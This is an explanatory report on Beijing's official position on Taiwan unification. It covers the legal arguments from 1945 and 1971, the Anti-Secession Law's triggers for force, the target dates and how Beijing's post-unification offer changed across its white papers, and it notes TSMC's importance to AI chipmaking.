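# Beijing's official position on Taiwan unification, and what Chinese officials and commentators say about TSMC

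## What does Beijing claim about Taiwan, and who speaks for it?

Taiwan is an island of about 23 million people off the south-east coast of China, with its own elected government, army and currency. Its official name is the Republic of China (ROC). The People's Republic of China (PRC), the state that the Communist Party has run from Beijing since 1949, has never governed the island. Beijing nonetheless considers Taiwan Chinese territory and holds that unification, which would bring Taiwan under PRC sovereignty, must happen. Foreign governments read Chinese statements about Taiwan closely because of the risk of war. Technology companies also read them because the AI industry depends on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which does most of its manufacturing on the island.

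### How the civil war left two governments

China's Qing dynasty ceded Taiwan to Japan in 1895 after losing a war, and Japan ruled it for fifty years. When Japan surrendered in 1945, the ROC governed China under Chiang Kai-shek and his party, the Kuomintang (KMT), and it took over the island. Civil war between the KMT and the Communists soon resumed, and the KMT lost. In 1949 the Communists founded the PRC, and Chiang's government retreated to Taiwan. It still called itself the Republic of China and kept China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. The two sides never signed a peace treaty. The KMT ruled Taiwan under martial law until 1987, after which the island became a democracy.

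Beijing treats the dispute as the unfinished part of that war. In *Mainland welcomes growing discussion in Taiwan on "one country, two systems"* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua blamed the long standoff on the unresolved civil war and foreign interference. This description supports the legal argument that foreign governments meddle in China's affairs when they arm Taiwan or deal with it officially, because a civil war is a domestic matter.

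### The legal case and Taipei's answer

Beijing argues that China got Taiwan back in 1945, that the PRC inherited all of China in 1949, and that the UN confirmed the inheritance in 1971.

In its white paper *The Taiwan Question and China's "Reunification" in the New Era* (2022), the PRC State Council, China's cabinet, concludes that China had recovered Taiwan "de jure and de facto" once Chinese officials accepted the Japanese surrender in Taipei on October 25, 1945. The main evidence is a set of wartime documents listed in the paper. In the Cairo Declaration of 1943, China, the United States and Britain said they intended Japan to return the territories it had taken from China, including Taiwan. The Potsdam Proclamation of July 1945 repeated that the Cairo terms "shall be carried out", and Japan accepted the proclamation when it surrendered.

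Beijing connects 1945 to the PRC's claim through an argument about succession. In its account, the government changed in 1949 but the state and its borders did not, so the PRC acquired everything the ROC had held, including sovereignty over Taiwan, which PRC troops had not reached. The argument depends on the ROC having lost its legal standing in 1949, although it continued to govern Taiwan.

General Assembly Resolution 2758, of October 1971, recognised the PRC's representatives as the only legitimate representatives of China at the UN and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek". It does not contain the word "Taiwan". In *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains the omission by arguing that only sovereign states send representatives to the UN and Taiwan was never one, so there were no Taiwanese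 representatives to expel. The ministry argues that the drafters could not have written "Republic of China" either, because the body using that name after 1949 was no longer the state that had signed the UN Charter in 1945. It also cites UN lawyers' opinions that the organisation considers Taiwan "a province of China with no separate status".

The ministry's account of the 1971 debate supports its case less firmly than it supposes. Washington tried to save Chiang's seat by moving to require a two-thirds majority for expulsion, which the Assembly rejected. It also backed a draft that would have seated both governments, but Resolution 2758 passed before that draft came to a vote. Members clearly decided who should occupy China's seat. Many speakers also said that Taiwan was part of China, but the Assembly adopted no text saying so.

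Taipei disputes every step of Beijing's argument. Its strongest document is the San Francisco Peace Treaty of 1951, in which Japan gave up Taiwan without naming a recipient. In *Foreign Minister Lin solemnly refutes Chinese Foreign Minister Wang's false claims* (2025), Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that the treaty superseded the Cairo and Potsdam declarations, which it considers political statements, and did not cede Taiwan to the PRC. Richard Bush, an American specialist on Taiwan, similarly told Radio Free Asia for *Do the Cairo and Potsdam Declarations "restore" Taiwan to China?* that the declarations only stated what the Allies intended, and that transferring territory at the time required a peace treaty. Beijing replies that the San Francisco treaty is void. Neither Chinese government signed it, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson quoted by the Taipei Times (2025)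 said that Beijing had never accepted it.

Taipei also makes a second argument. According to Taiwan News, the same foreign ministry has maintained that the Cairo and Potsdam declarations and the Japanese surrender affirm the ROC's sovereignty over Taiwan, since the PRC did not yet exist. Both arguments conclude that the PRC has no title to Taiwan, but they are difficult to reconcile. If the treaty superseded those documents, the ROC can hardly also base its title on them.

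Taiwan's government says Resolution 2758 neither mentions Taiwan nor gives the PRC the right to represent it, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan refutes China's position paper on U.N. resolution 2758* (2025). The US State Department agrees that the resolution does not bar Taiwan from taking part in the UN system. American officials go further and deny that any of the documents, including the San Francisco treaty, settled the island's final status. Mei (2025) objects to this position in *Debunking rhetoric about 'Taiwan's undetermined status'*, a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily. In September 2026, Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, again said that the resolution had nothing to do with Taiwan. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied by citing the Cairo and Potsdam declarations, according to Global Times' *Lai authorities' distortion of UNGA Resolution 2758 exposes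 separatist nature* (2026).

### The political vocabulary

The foreign ministry's position paper sets out Beijing's **one-China principle** in three parts: there is one China, Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and the PRC government is the sole legal government of the whole of China. The ministry says 183 countries have relations with China on this basis, but not all of them have endorsed the claim about Taiwan. In the 1978 communiqué with Beijing, the United States "recognizes" the PRC as China's sole legal government but only "acknowledges the Chinese position" that Taiwan belongs to China. The Chinese version of the State Council's white paper loses this distinction by using the same verb, *chengren*, in both places.

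The **1992 Consensus** is a disputed understanding from talks that year between semi-official bodies from the two sides. It holds that both sides belong to one China. The KMT has traditionally added that each side may interpret "China" in its own way, which let the party keep using the word to mean the ROC. The State Council's version does not include this addition and describes the consensus as embodying the one-China principle. Beijing makes accepting the consensus a condition of talks. When Xi Jinping, China's leader, met the KMT's chairwoman, Cheng Li-wun, in April 2026, he called the consensus and opposition to independence the "common political foundation" for dialogue, according to Newsgd (2026).

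**One country, two systems** is Beijing's formula for Taiwan after unification. Taiwan would be under PRC sovereignty but have a separate local social system and a degree of autonomy. The Party devised the formula under Deng Xiaoping and applied it first to Hong Kong and Macao. A government spokesperson said in Xinhua's *Chinese mainland welcomes more discussion from Taiwan on reunification* (2026) that it remains "the basic policy".

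Taiwan's two main parties disagree on these questions. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), Lai's party, has held the presidency since 2016. It rejects the 1992 Consensus and holds that the ROC and the PRC are not subordinate to each other. Beijing calls that separatism, and the two governments have had no official contact since the DPP took office, as the Associated Press noted in The Journal's *Taiwan's opposition leader meets China's Xi Jinping as both sides call for peace* (2026). The KMT accepts the consensus. Cheng went further in Focus Taiwan's *Returning to 'one China' status quo key to restarting talks* (2026), describing the status quo itself as both sides belonging to "one China". Before she met Xi, Taiwan's government asked her to tell him that neither side is subordinate to the other, that Taiwan must decide its future democratically and that China must stop its military harassment.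 Her public remarks included none of these points, as Bruyas (2026) observed in *Cheng-Xi talks revive 1992 Consensus, expose Taiwan's divide*.

### What TSMC makes

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other firms. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on it to make their accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. In 2026 nearly every major accelerator family was moving to TSMC's N3 production process, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*; the research firm SemiAnalysis expects AI could take 86 percent of N3 capacity by 2027. The market researcher TrendForce put TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market at a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, Focus Taiwan reported. That figure includes older and simpler chips, so it understates TSMC's position in advanced ones,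 where it has few competitors. Its more advanced processes, those of 7 nanometres and below, brought in 74 percent of its wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*. An AI developer that lost access to TSMC could not quickly switch foundries, because engineers design each chip for a particular foundry's process.

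### Whose words count

In December 2016 the Guardian ran a headline saying that China should plan to take Taiwan by force, which it attributed to "state media". The source was an editorial in the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) uses the episode to show how reporters on deadline quote the most available Chinese source rather than the most authoritative one. The article also cites a rule from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, that a statement's authority depends on its issuer's rank in the institutional hierarchy, not on how fierce it sounds.

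The table applies that rule to the kinds of statement that bear on Taiwan, from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of statement | Example | Whose authority it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 | The national legislature |
| Party Congress report | Xi's report to the 20th Congress, October 2022 | The Party leadership, once every five years |
| White paper | The August 2022 paper on Taiwan | The State Council |
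| Leader's speech | Xi's remarks to the KMT delegation, April 2026 | The leader |
| Taiwan Affairs Office briefing | Spokesperson Zhu Fenglian on "one country, two systems", September 23, 2026 | The State Council office that handles Taiwan policy |
| State media commentary | Mei on Taiwan's legal status | At most the newspaper, and often only the writer |
| Scholar at a government think tank | The economist Chen Wenling's 2022 remark about seizing TSMC | The scholar |
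| Retired officer or online pundit | Social media posts by Hu Xijin, former editor of the Global Times | The author |

The top rows are only loosely ranked. The Party decides policy and the legislature enacts it, so a Party Congress report may be the better guide to where policy is going, while a law stays in force until the legislature changes it. Briefings are official, but spokespeople use them to apply existing policy to current news.

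State media need the most care because their authority varies widely. An editorial in the People's Daily represents the paper and, through it, the Party's Central Committee. The paper's commentaries under the pen name Zhong Sheng, a homophone for "voice of China", carry less authority. Michael Swaine, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, counts them as semi-authoritative in *Recent Chinese Views on the Taiwan Issue* (2021), though elsewhere he has called them at best a prominent kind of non-authoritative source. The Global Times belongs to the People's Daily but is a commercial paper, and Miller says nothing in it is authoritative in a meaningful sense. But when it reports what a ministry spokesperson said, as it did with Mao Ning, those words have the ministry's authority. According to Novasia's *Please Avoid Chinese Tabloid*, retired generals and professors often write the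 paper's opinion pieces, and influential officials seldom do.

Foreign reports readily attribute the views of scholars at government institutes to "China" because the state pays them, but these scholars have no authority to speak for the ministries above them. Editors and censors check that an article stays within permitted limits, which is a much lower bar than approving it as policy. The government can let a proposal circulate, watch the reaction and disown it without consequence. In 2021 the Global Times urged Beijing to fly fighter jets over Taiwan, leaving Taipei to either accept the patrols or start a war. Swaine found no sign in authoritative statements from the same period that Beijing planned such flights. Commentary of this kind, along with media misreadings of government notices, became so prominent that official outlets had to deny rumours of war.

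Such writing is still worth reading. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who studies Chinese nationalism, told The China Project that early unofficial commentary indicates the domestic pressure on the government, though the government is allowing that pressure to exist. It also marks "the bounds of acceptable policy debate", and if a piece later disappears, its author went too far. Authoritative statements on Taiwan barely change. Swaine found nearly the same sentences in the government's annual work reports year after year. Unofficial writers discuss what those sentences leave out, such as the military balance or the uses of coercion. By 2021 a growing number of them thought that even a "peaceful" unification would probably take some non-violent coercion. Their views are evidence of opinion among Chinese specialists, but Swaine warns that public sources of any rank cannot show conclusively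 what the leadership intends.

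## When does Beijing say it would use force, and has it set a date?

The main Chinese legal text on using force against Taiwan is the *Anti-Secession Law*, which China's legislature, the National People's Congress, passed on March 14, 2005. It lists three situations in which the state would turn to "non-peaceful means", a phrase that covers force and other kinds of coercion. The law sets no deadline for unification, and Beijing has never published one elsewhere.

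### Why Beijing passed the Anti-Secession Law

Chen Shui-bian, Taiwan's first DPP president, had angered Beijing by saying that there was one country on each side of the Taiwan Strait. He held two referendums alongside the presidential election of March 2004. Both failed because too few people voted, but Chen narrowly won a second term after promising a referendum on a new constitution in 2006. Chinese leaders feared that Taiwan would reach formal independence through its own legal procedures. Wang Zhaoguo, who presented the Anti-Secession Law to China's legislature, made this argument for it, according to RANE's *China, Taiwan and the Anti-Secession Law* (2005).

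By the time of the vote on the Anti-Secession Law, a move toward independence had become less likely. The KMT and its allies had kept their majority in Taiwan's legislature in December 2004, and in February Chen had promised not to declare independence or drop the name Republic of China. Lin and Lai's *Employing "Non-Peaceful" Means Against Taiwan* (2024), a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives differing explanations of why Beijing still passed the law. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, thinks the drafting had gone too far to call off. I-Chung Lai, who heads a Taiwanese think tank, thinks Hu Jintao, then China's leader, wanted to concentrate on the economy and used the law to satisfy hardliners while restraining them by tying the use of force to a procedure. The Jamestown Foundation's *Anti-Secession Law Provocation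 or Compromise* also describes the law as probably a compromise.

The drafters changed the bill's name at the last moment from a unification law to an anti-secession law. Some commentators found this conciliatory, because avoiding secession requires less of Taiwan than unifying does. Others pointed out that a "unification" law would have implied that China was divided, which Beijing denies.

Much of the law deals with peaceful means of unification. Article 7 provides for talks "on an equal footing", in stages and in flexible forms, on subjects including a formal end to hostilities, the political status of Taiwan's authorities and the island's room for international activity. Clarke notes that the law does not make the 1992 Consensus a condition of talks, although Beijing now does. But the offer was never quite unconditional, because Article 5 describes the one-China principle as the basis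 of peaceful unification.

### The three triggers

Under Article 8, the state would use non-peaceful means if:

1. "Taiwan independence" forces "cause the fact of Taiwan's secession from China";
2. "major incidents entailing Taiwan's secession" occur; or
3. the possibilities for peaceful unification are "completely exhausted".

Bing Ling, a law professor at the University of Sydney, considered in *Talking Points* (2025) which acts would meet the first condition. A formal declaration of independence plainly would. Ling thinks that deleting the two provisions of the ROC constitution that imply one China would too, and that renaming the state "Republic of Taiwan" might. Speeches evidently do not meet it, since Lai Ching-te and his predecessor, Tsai Ing-wen, both said repeatedly that Taiwan was already independent, and Beijing did not respond with force. In practice the first condition seems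 to require a legal act, although Beijing could cite the words "under any name or by any means" to argue that much more would meet it.

Ling says people generally take the second trigger to mean foreign intervention, such as American recognition of Taiwan or the arrival of American troops. The Chinese wording of the trigger describes an incident that "will lead to" secession, so Beijing could act before Taiwan's status had changed. Beijing has so far shown more restraint than the wording requires. In 2008 both of Taiwan's main parties put referendums on UN membership to voters, and I-Chung Lai observes that Beijing did nothing to stop them. In 2021 Tsai confirmed that a small number of American soldiers were training Taiwanese forces. Beijing protested but did not invoke Article 8.

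The third trigger is the vaguest because it requires no specific event. Beijing could invoke it if Taiwan's voters keep electing presidents who reject the 1992 Consensus, as they did in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and no major party accepts "one country, two systems". A retired Chinese general argued during Tsai's first year in office that the possibilities for peaceful unification had already run out and that Beijing should act. The government has continued to say that peaceful unification is achievable. The law doesn't define when those possibilities have run out, so Beijing alone decides. Ling calls the provision "very wide and ambiguous". He doubts that it applies for now, because the August 2022 white paper, which describes force as a last resort, does not mention it. That is a reasonable reading of current policy, but the legislature has not repealed the clause.

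Jacques deLisle, another American legal scholar in the CSIS collection, finds these conditions less specific than those in the State Council's 2000 white paper, which threatened force if Taipei refused indefinitely to negotiate. None of these conditions mentions foreign sanctions, which Chen Wenling treated as a reason to act in the 2022 remark about TSMC.

### Who decides, and what happens to civilians

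Under Article 8, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, decide on non-peaceful means and carry them out, then must "promptly report" to the legislature's Standing Committee. It is unusual for executive bodies to hold this power. Zhu Zhongyi (2005), in *戰爭決定權授權的憲法透視*, a study of war powers, points out that China's constitution gives decisions on war and peace to the full legislature. The Standing Committee can declare a state of war only if China is attacked or has a treaty duty to join a common defence. A more recent Chinese commentary, *《反分裂国家法》非和平方式条款的规范释义*, describes the power as joint, with the military commission leading.

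I-Chung Lai thinks this procedure may have slowed hardliners under Hu but would hardly restrain Xi, who chairs the commission himself. He suggests foreign governments could treat the start of the procedure as an early warning of war. That warning might come late, because the law requires a report only after the decision.

"Non-peaceful means" could begin with steps short of an invasion. Yu-Jie Chen, a Taiwanese legal scholar, reports that Chinese writers use the term to include economic warfare, sanctions on individuals, suspended exchanges and a blockade.

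The state promises in Article 9 to "exert its utmost" to protect the lives and property of Taiwanese civilians and of foreigners on the island, and to minimise losses, but the law provides no way to enforce this. Clarke is also troubled by an argument from You Zhiqiang, a prolific Chinese academic, that international law does not govern what a state does to preserve its own territory. Clarke replies that the Geneva Conventions also contain rules for internal conflicts, so calling Taiwan a domestic matter would not free Beijing from them. He attributes You's view to Beijing, but the only evidence he gives is one apparently approved scholar.

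### "Shall employ" or "may employ"

In the law's official English translation, the state "shall employ" non-peaceful means once a condition is met, which sounds like an order. The Chinese text uses 得 (*dé*), which normally means "may" in legal writing. The same character, pronounced *děi*, means "must" in everyday speech but not in statutes. However, the drafters used the more common word for "may", 可以 (*kěyǐ*), elsewhere in the law, for example in the provision that talks "may" proceed in stages.

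Legal scholars have read the clause both as permission to act and as an obligation. Zhu says it permits the sudden use of force, and Yu-Jie Chen paraphrases it as setting conditions under which China "may employ" such means. Keith Hand, an American law professor, quotes the official English translation in *Waging External Struggle Through Law* (2022) and concludes that China declared itself "legally bound to respond" to secessionist activity. The permissive reading better fits the Chinese text, which is the version the legislature passed.

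In Clarke's view of the law, the difference is smaller than it looks, because the Chinese government needed no statute to permit an attack and no court could order one. The English wording matters mainly as a threat, since a government that has told the world it "shall" act will find it politically harder to back down.

### The 2024 guidelines and the idea of a unification law

In May 2024 China's highest court, its chief prosecutors and three ministries adopted 22-article guidelines on punishing "Taiwan independence" diehards, and published them on June 21. The guidelines interpret the existing criminal law and cite the Anti-Secession Law as part of their basis. The crimes they list include organising a referendum to change Taiwan's status and promoting its entry into organisations open only to states. A catch-all clause covers any other attempt to separate Taiwan from China. The gravest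 cases carry the death penalty, and courts may try defendants in their absence.

Clarke (2024), in *China's Anti-Secession Law*, calls the guidelines "a major escalation". The 2005 law threatened Taiwan as a political body, whereas the guidelines target individuals. Because Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, the guidelines could in principle apply to anyone anywhere who advocates independence. Ling considers the provision for trials in absentia mostly symbolic so far and says China rarely prosecutes foreigners for security offences committed abroad. Taiwanese who travel to China face a greater risk. Police there detained the independence activist Yang Chih-yuan in August 2022, and a court sentenced him to nine years in prison in August 2024. Yu-Jie Chen identifies his case as the first tried under the guidelines.

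The guidelines also give Beijing a way to respond to what it calls gradual independence, the small steps that would never clearly meet the conditions in Article 8. DeLisle sees the guidelines as a move away from the 2005 law's emphasis on war, but they do not replace that law. Goto's *習近平政権の台湾政策における「法的アプローチ」*, a Japanese study of Xi's legal approach to Taiwan, finds that Xi's government now interprets the law with more emphasis on achieving unification.

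Some Chinese commentators want a unification law. In March 2022 Zhang Lianqi, a member of China's top political advisory body, proposed one that would oblige every citizen, including the people of Taiwan, to promote unification. Yu-Jie Chen thinks Beijing is unlikely to pass such a law with a deadline, because a date would limit the Party's options and missing it would damage the Party at home. Beijing had not passed a unification law when she wrote in 2024, and in May 2025 Ling still described the Anti-Secession Law as China's main statute on Taiwan.

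### What Xi told the Party Congress in 2022

Xi (2022), in his *Report to the 20th National Congress of the Communist Party of China*, said the Party would "continue to strive for peaceful reunification with the greatest sincerity and the utmost effort" but would "never promise to renounce the use of force" and reserved "the option of taking all measures necessary". He said this was directed at "interference by outside forces" and "the few separatists" who seek independence, and was "by no means targeted at our Taiwan compatriots". The distinction allows Beijing to threaten war while courting the Taiwanese public, though missiles and blockades would harm that public too.

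Xi's report to the previous congress, in 2017, ended its Taiwan passage with a vow never to allow anyone to separate "any part of Chinese territory from China". The passage had no sentence reserving the right to use force. Minxin Pei, a political scientist who quotes the vow and compares the two reports in *Policy Continuity with Rhetorical Escalation* (2022), thinks the 2022 ending's stronger emphasis on outside interference is perhaps the only real difference.

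Chatham House's *Xi Jinping shows the world he is taking a tougher line* (2022), published on the day of the speech, called the new sentence "more hawkish language". It quoted Xi as not excluding force "as a last resort", but those words do not appear in the Taiwan passage of Xi's full report.

Other specialists saw continuity. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, wrote in *Around the Halls* (2022) that the language was firm but "largely familiar", and that earlier leaders had also declined to rule out force. *China's 20th Party Congress Report* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2022), a CSIS analysis, also found no major shift. It noted two smaller changes: the new reference to foreign interference and a claim that China had strengthened its "strategic initiative" on unification.

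The two readings differ partly because they rest on different comparisons. The text is harsher than the 2017 report but hardly differs from policy as it stood in 2022. The white paper had included nearly the same sentence two months earlier, and Xi had said much the same in January 2019. Chatham House is right about the tone, but the new wording is poor evidence that Beijing had become more ready to attack.

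Delegates also amended the Party constitution at the congress, adding a commitment to "resolutely oppose and contain Taiwan independence", in Hass's wording. This document binds the Party and is separate from the state constitution, although Hass calls it the PRC's charter. The amendment makes opposing independence a standing duty for Party members but sets no deadline for unification.

### Where 2027, 2035 and 2049 come from

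All three dates come from Chinese plans, which is why they sound like deadlines. The plans concern military strength and national development.

In October 2020, the Party leadership announced a "centenary goal" for 2027, the 100th anniversary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Lin and colleagues describe this as a short-term target that should speed up military modernisation and keep the later goals within reach. Xi set those later goals in his 2017 report, calling for the PLA to basically complete its modernisation by 2035 and become a "world-class" force by mid-century. A stronger military would give Beijing more options against Taiwan, but these targets are for modernisation and do not set a date for using force.

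There is a stronger basis for inferring a deadline of 2049, the centenary of the PRC. The Party aims to achieve "national rejuvenation", its term for restoring China's wealth and power, by the middle of the century, and Xi's 2022 report calls unification "a natural requirement" for rejuvenation. Together, these imply unification by about 2049. Pei thinks that linking unification to rejuvenation notably raised the importance of the Taiwan issue, although Lin and colleagues find the same link in the 2017 report. Neither report sets a timetable for unification, and the Party could change its definition of rejuvenation.

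Xi has added to the urgency by saying that the Taiwan question should not pass endlessly from one generation to the next. Ling agrees that Xi wants progress but sees no clear evidence that he has decided to use force. A secret deadline is possible. Ling points out that Beijing would gain little by announcing one, since uncertainty puts pressure on Taiwan without committing China to anything.

### Commentators who want to wait and commentators who do not

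Chinese writers argue about timing more openly than officials do. In May 2020, nationalists online were urging Beijing to exploit the pandemic and seize Taiwan. Qiao Liang, a retired air force general with a reputation as a hawk, advised against it. The South China Morning Post reported that he said an attack would be too costly and that national rejuvenation mattered more than taking the island. He did not reject force in principle.

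Jin Canrong, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in early 2022 that the leadership would very likely move toward armed unification by 2027. He based the date in this forecast on the PLA centenary, much as foreign analysts do. Tian Feilong, a nationalist law professor at Beihang University, set no date. In an article on a 2020 speech by the head of China's legislature, he argued that the Anti-Secession Law aims at "complete unification" and leaves no room for "appeasement".

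None of these men had the authority to set policy. Counting the voices on each side would also be misleading. In its account of the 2005 law, the Jamestown Foundation observed that Chinese media published dovish views less often than nationalist ones, and in more guarded form. Advocates of patience may therefore be more common inside the system than in print.

### Xi's speech of November 2026

Xi spoke about unification again on November 12, 2026, at a ceremony in Beijing for the 160th birthday of Sun Yat-sen, the revolutionary whom both the PRC and the ROC honour. Unification "must be realised, and it will certainly be realised", he said, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says Taiwan 'reunification' must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026). He promised to pursue it peacefully, offered talks based on the one-China principle and did not mention force.

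The timing may explain the milder tone. Xi was a week away from hosting an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where he was due to meet President Trump, and Taiwan was about to hold local elections. The Anti-Secession Law remained in place, so omitting the threat did not withdraw it. Liang Wen-chieh, a spokesman for the Taiwanese government's Mainland Affairs Council, said the wording on unification had changed little.

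The same day, Taiwan's defence ministry reported a Chinese "joint combat readiness patrol" around the island involving warships and 29 military aircraft, including J-16 fighters and drones. The PLA operates near Taiwan daily, so the patrol may not have been timed to coincide with the speech.

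## What does Beijing offer Taiwan after unification?

The State Council's white paper of August 10, 2022 is the fullest official account of Taiwan's future under the PRC. It was Beijing's third white paper on Taiwan and the first under Xi. It came out days after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei, and just after the PLA held large exercises around the island in protest, but it does not mention her. Qi (2023), in *Beijing's Third White Paper on the Taiwan Issue*, thinks Beijing wrote it partly for foreign governments and partly for a domestic audience, including nationalists who found its Taiwan policy too soft.

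### Why Beijing thinks time is on its side

In the white paper, the PRC State Council argues that China's growth will decide the outcome, whichever party governs Taiwan. It cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that the mainland's economy was 7.2 times the size of Taiwan's in 1980 and 22.1 times in 2021. In its view, a richer China can deter separatists and foreign governments and attract Taiwanese students, workers and companies, whose ties to the mainland would gradually draw the two societies together.

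The figures support the claim about deterrence better than the claim about attraction, because they compare total output. The mainland has about 1.4 billion people, while Taiwan has 23 million. By the paper's numbers, the mainland produced little more than a third as much per person as Taiwan in 2021.

The State Council calls peaceful unification its "first choice" and force "the last resort taken under compelling circumstances". The 2000 white paper had nearly the same wording, so this was not a new concession. The English and Chinese versions of the statement differ on when Beijing would use force. In the English version, it would take "drastic measures" only if separatists or foreign forces crossed its red lines, while the Chinese version also covers provocation. Neither version defines the red lines, and the legal conditions for using force are still those in Article 8 of the Anti-Secession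 Law.

### The terms and their two conditions

Under Beijing's offer, Taiwan would become a special administrative region, like Hong Kong and Macao, with "a high degree of autonomy". It would keep its social system and way of life, and its system and the mainland's would develop side by side "for a long time to come", though Beijing gives no number of years. Beijing would protect private property, religious belief and "lawful rights and interests". The State Council does not say whether Taiwan would keep its competitive elections or its free press.

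Foreign countries could continue their economic and cultural relations with the island. Foreign governments and international organisations would need Beijing's approval to open official offices there, including consulates. The State Council also assures other governments that unification would not harm their legitimate interests, including their economic interests in Taiwan, though it never mentions semiconductors.

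Taiwan's autonomy would depend on China's "sovereignty, security and development interests" being guaranteed. The State Council does not say who would judge whether this condition is met, but it describes "two systems" as subordinate to "one country", so the central government presumably would. Because the condition includes "development interests", it could cover economic policy as well as defence.

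Beijing also sets a condition on who would govern Taiwan. Taiwan's people would be "masters of the region" if they "support reunification of the country and rejuvenation of the nation". Cherry Hitkari, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that Beijing does not say what would happen to everyone else. The State Council attributes their doubts largely to separatist propaganda and promises "patience and tolerance" while it corrects them. Lu Shaye, China's ambassador to France, said more bluntly that the Taiwanese would need to be "re-educated". An ambassador speaks for the government abroad but does not set Taiwan policy, and the white paper contains no plan for re-education.

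All three white papers use the Chinese phrase 当家作主 (*dāngjiā zuòzhǔ*), to be master in one's own house. In its 1993 white paper, the State Council called the wish of Taiwan's people to run the island in this sense "reasonable and justified". In 2000 it said its policy fully respected that wish. In 2022 it added the political condition, restricting the promise to supporters of unification.

### What Beijing promised in 1993 and 2000

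The 1993 paper covered self-government in the most detail of the three. The PRC State Council's *The One-China Principle and the Taiwan Issue*, published in 2000, gave a shorter summary and added a promise of looser terms than those for Hong Kong and Macao.

| Subject | 1993 | 2000 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social system | Taiwan keeps capitalism; neither system swallows the other | Taiwan keeps capitalism for a long time | Taiwan keeps its "current social system" |
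| Courts | Independent judiciary with the power of final judgment | Not listed | Not listed |
| Armed forces | Taiwan keeps its own | Not listed | Not listed |
| Finances | Taiwan manages its own | Not listed | No promise of control; revenue can go towards living standards |
| Mainland troops and administrators | None sent | None sent | Not mentioned |
| Foreign relations | Taiwan may sign commercial and cultural agreements | International activities open to negotiation | Economic and cultural ties continue; official offices need Beijing's approval |
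| Comparison with Hong Kong | None made | Looser terms for Taiwan | None made |
| Subjects for talks | Any, if Taiwan accepts one China | Any, if Taiwan accepts one China | Political differences, on the basis of one China and the 1992 Consensus |

Of the changes, the omission of the pledge not to send troops or administrators to Taiwan drew the most attention. *China withdraws promise not to send troops to Taiwan after unification*, a Reuters report carried by Inquirer, said the omission signalled that Xi had decided to grant less autonomy. Axios' *Beijing removes pledge not to send troops to Taiwan in new policy* also described the pledge as withdrawn. Qi concludes that Beijing now proposes a "politically more conservative version" of the formula, after tightening its control of Hong Kong.

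Steiner (2022), in *China's New (Old) Taiwan White Paper*, thinks much of the change is in tone, though he finds the missing pledge worrying. He also mistakenly lists the "high degree of autonomy" among the deletions, but the 2022 white paper still promises it.

Beijing has arguably left the missing terms open. The State Council says it will work out the specifics with "full consideration to the realities in Taiwan" and to proposals from both sides. It describes the two earlier papers as comprehensive statements of policy and does not disown anything in them. The 2000 paper's summary of the formula had already left out Taiwan's courts, armed forces and finances, so leaving out a promise does not by itself cancel it.

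The omission of the pledge not to send troops to Taiwan is harder to explain this way. The State Council made the pledge in 1993 and repeated it in 2000, then left it out of a later paper that reuses much of the earlier wording, so the omission was probably deliberate. The later paper also drops the promise of looser terms than Hong Kong's and the statement that any question could be discussed under the one-China principle. Dropping that statement weakens the argument that Beijing's terms are open to discussion, because it was the clearest invitation to negotiate.

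Taipei could still ask in talks to keep its own army or courts. But it would have to bargain for terms that Beijing used to offer in advance, starting from a text that no longer promises Taiwan more autonomy than Hong Kong, where the PLA keeps a garrison.

### The offer in 2025 and 2026

Beijing returned to the subject in October 2025, around the 80th anniversary of Japan's surrender of Taiwan. The Taiwan Security Monitor reports that Wang Huning, a member of the Party's top leadership body, told a conference marking the anniversary that unification would improve seven areas of life on the island, including the economy, energy supply, security and welfare. Over the next three days Xinhua published three commentaries under the name "Zhong Taiwen". Lingua Sinica's *Bullying Bylines* identifies this as a pen name that is a homophone for "China commentary on the Taiwan issue".

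The series has more authority than an ordinary opinion piece. China Daily's *Benefits of reunification envisioned* (2025) attributes the articles to the Taiwan Affairs Office, whose spokeswoman summarised them at a news conference, although the state broadcaster CGTN introduced Zhong as a current affairs commentator whose opinions were his own. The articles are best read as the office's case to the Taiwanese public, with less authority than a white paper.

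*Benefits of cross-Straits development and reunification* (Zhong, 2025) repeats the white paper's promises on property, religion and consulates and adds economic ones. Taiwanese goods would enter the mainland without tariffs, consumer prices on the island would fall, and the state would help pay for roads, railways and airports. Taiwan's leading industries, including integrated circuits, would combine with the mainland's.

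In the same article, Zhong says money from Taiwan's current defence budget could go to health care, education and social security. He does not say Taiwan would lose its armed forces, but the proposal fits poorly with the 1993 promise that Taiwan could keep them. He also says Taiwan would practise "patriots governing Taiwan", which turns the white paper's preference for supporters of unification into a principle of government.

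Another article in the series, *Achieving China's reunification is inevitable and irresistible* (Zhong, 2025), says that if the two sides "sit down to talk" and come up with a reasonable "two systems" proposal, Taiwan would keep its social system with a high degree of autonomy, and its people could take a larger part in governing China. It also says there is "only one path for Taiwan", so the talks would settle how Taiwan unifies, with no option to decline.

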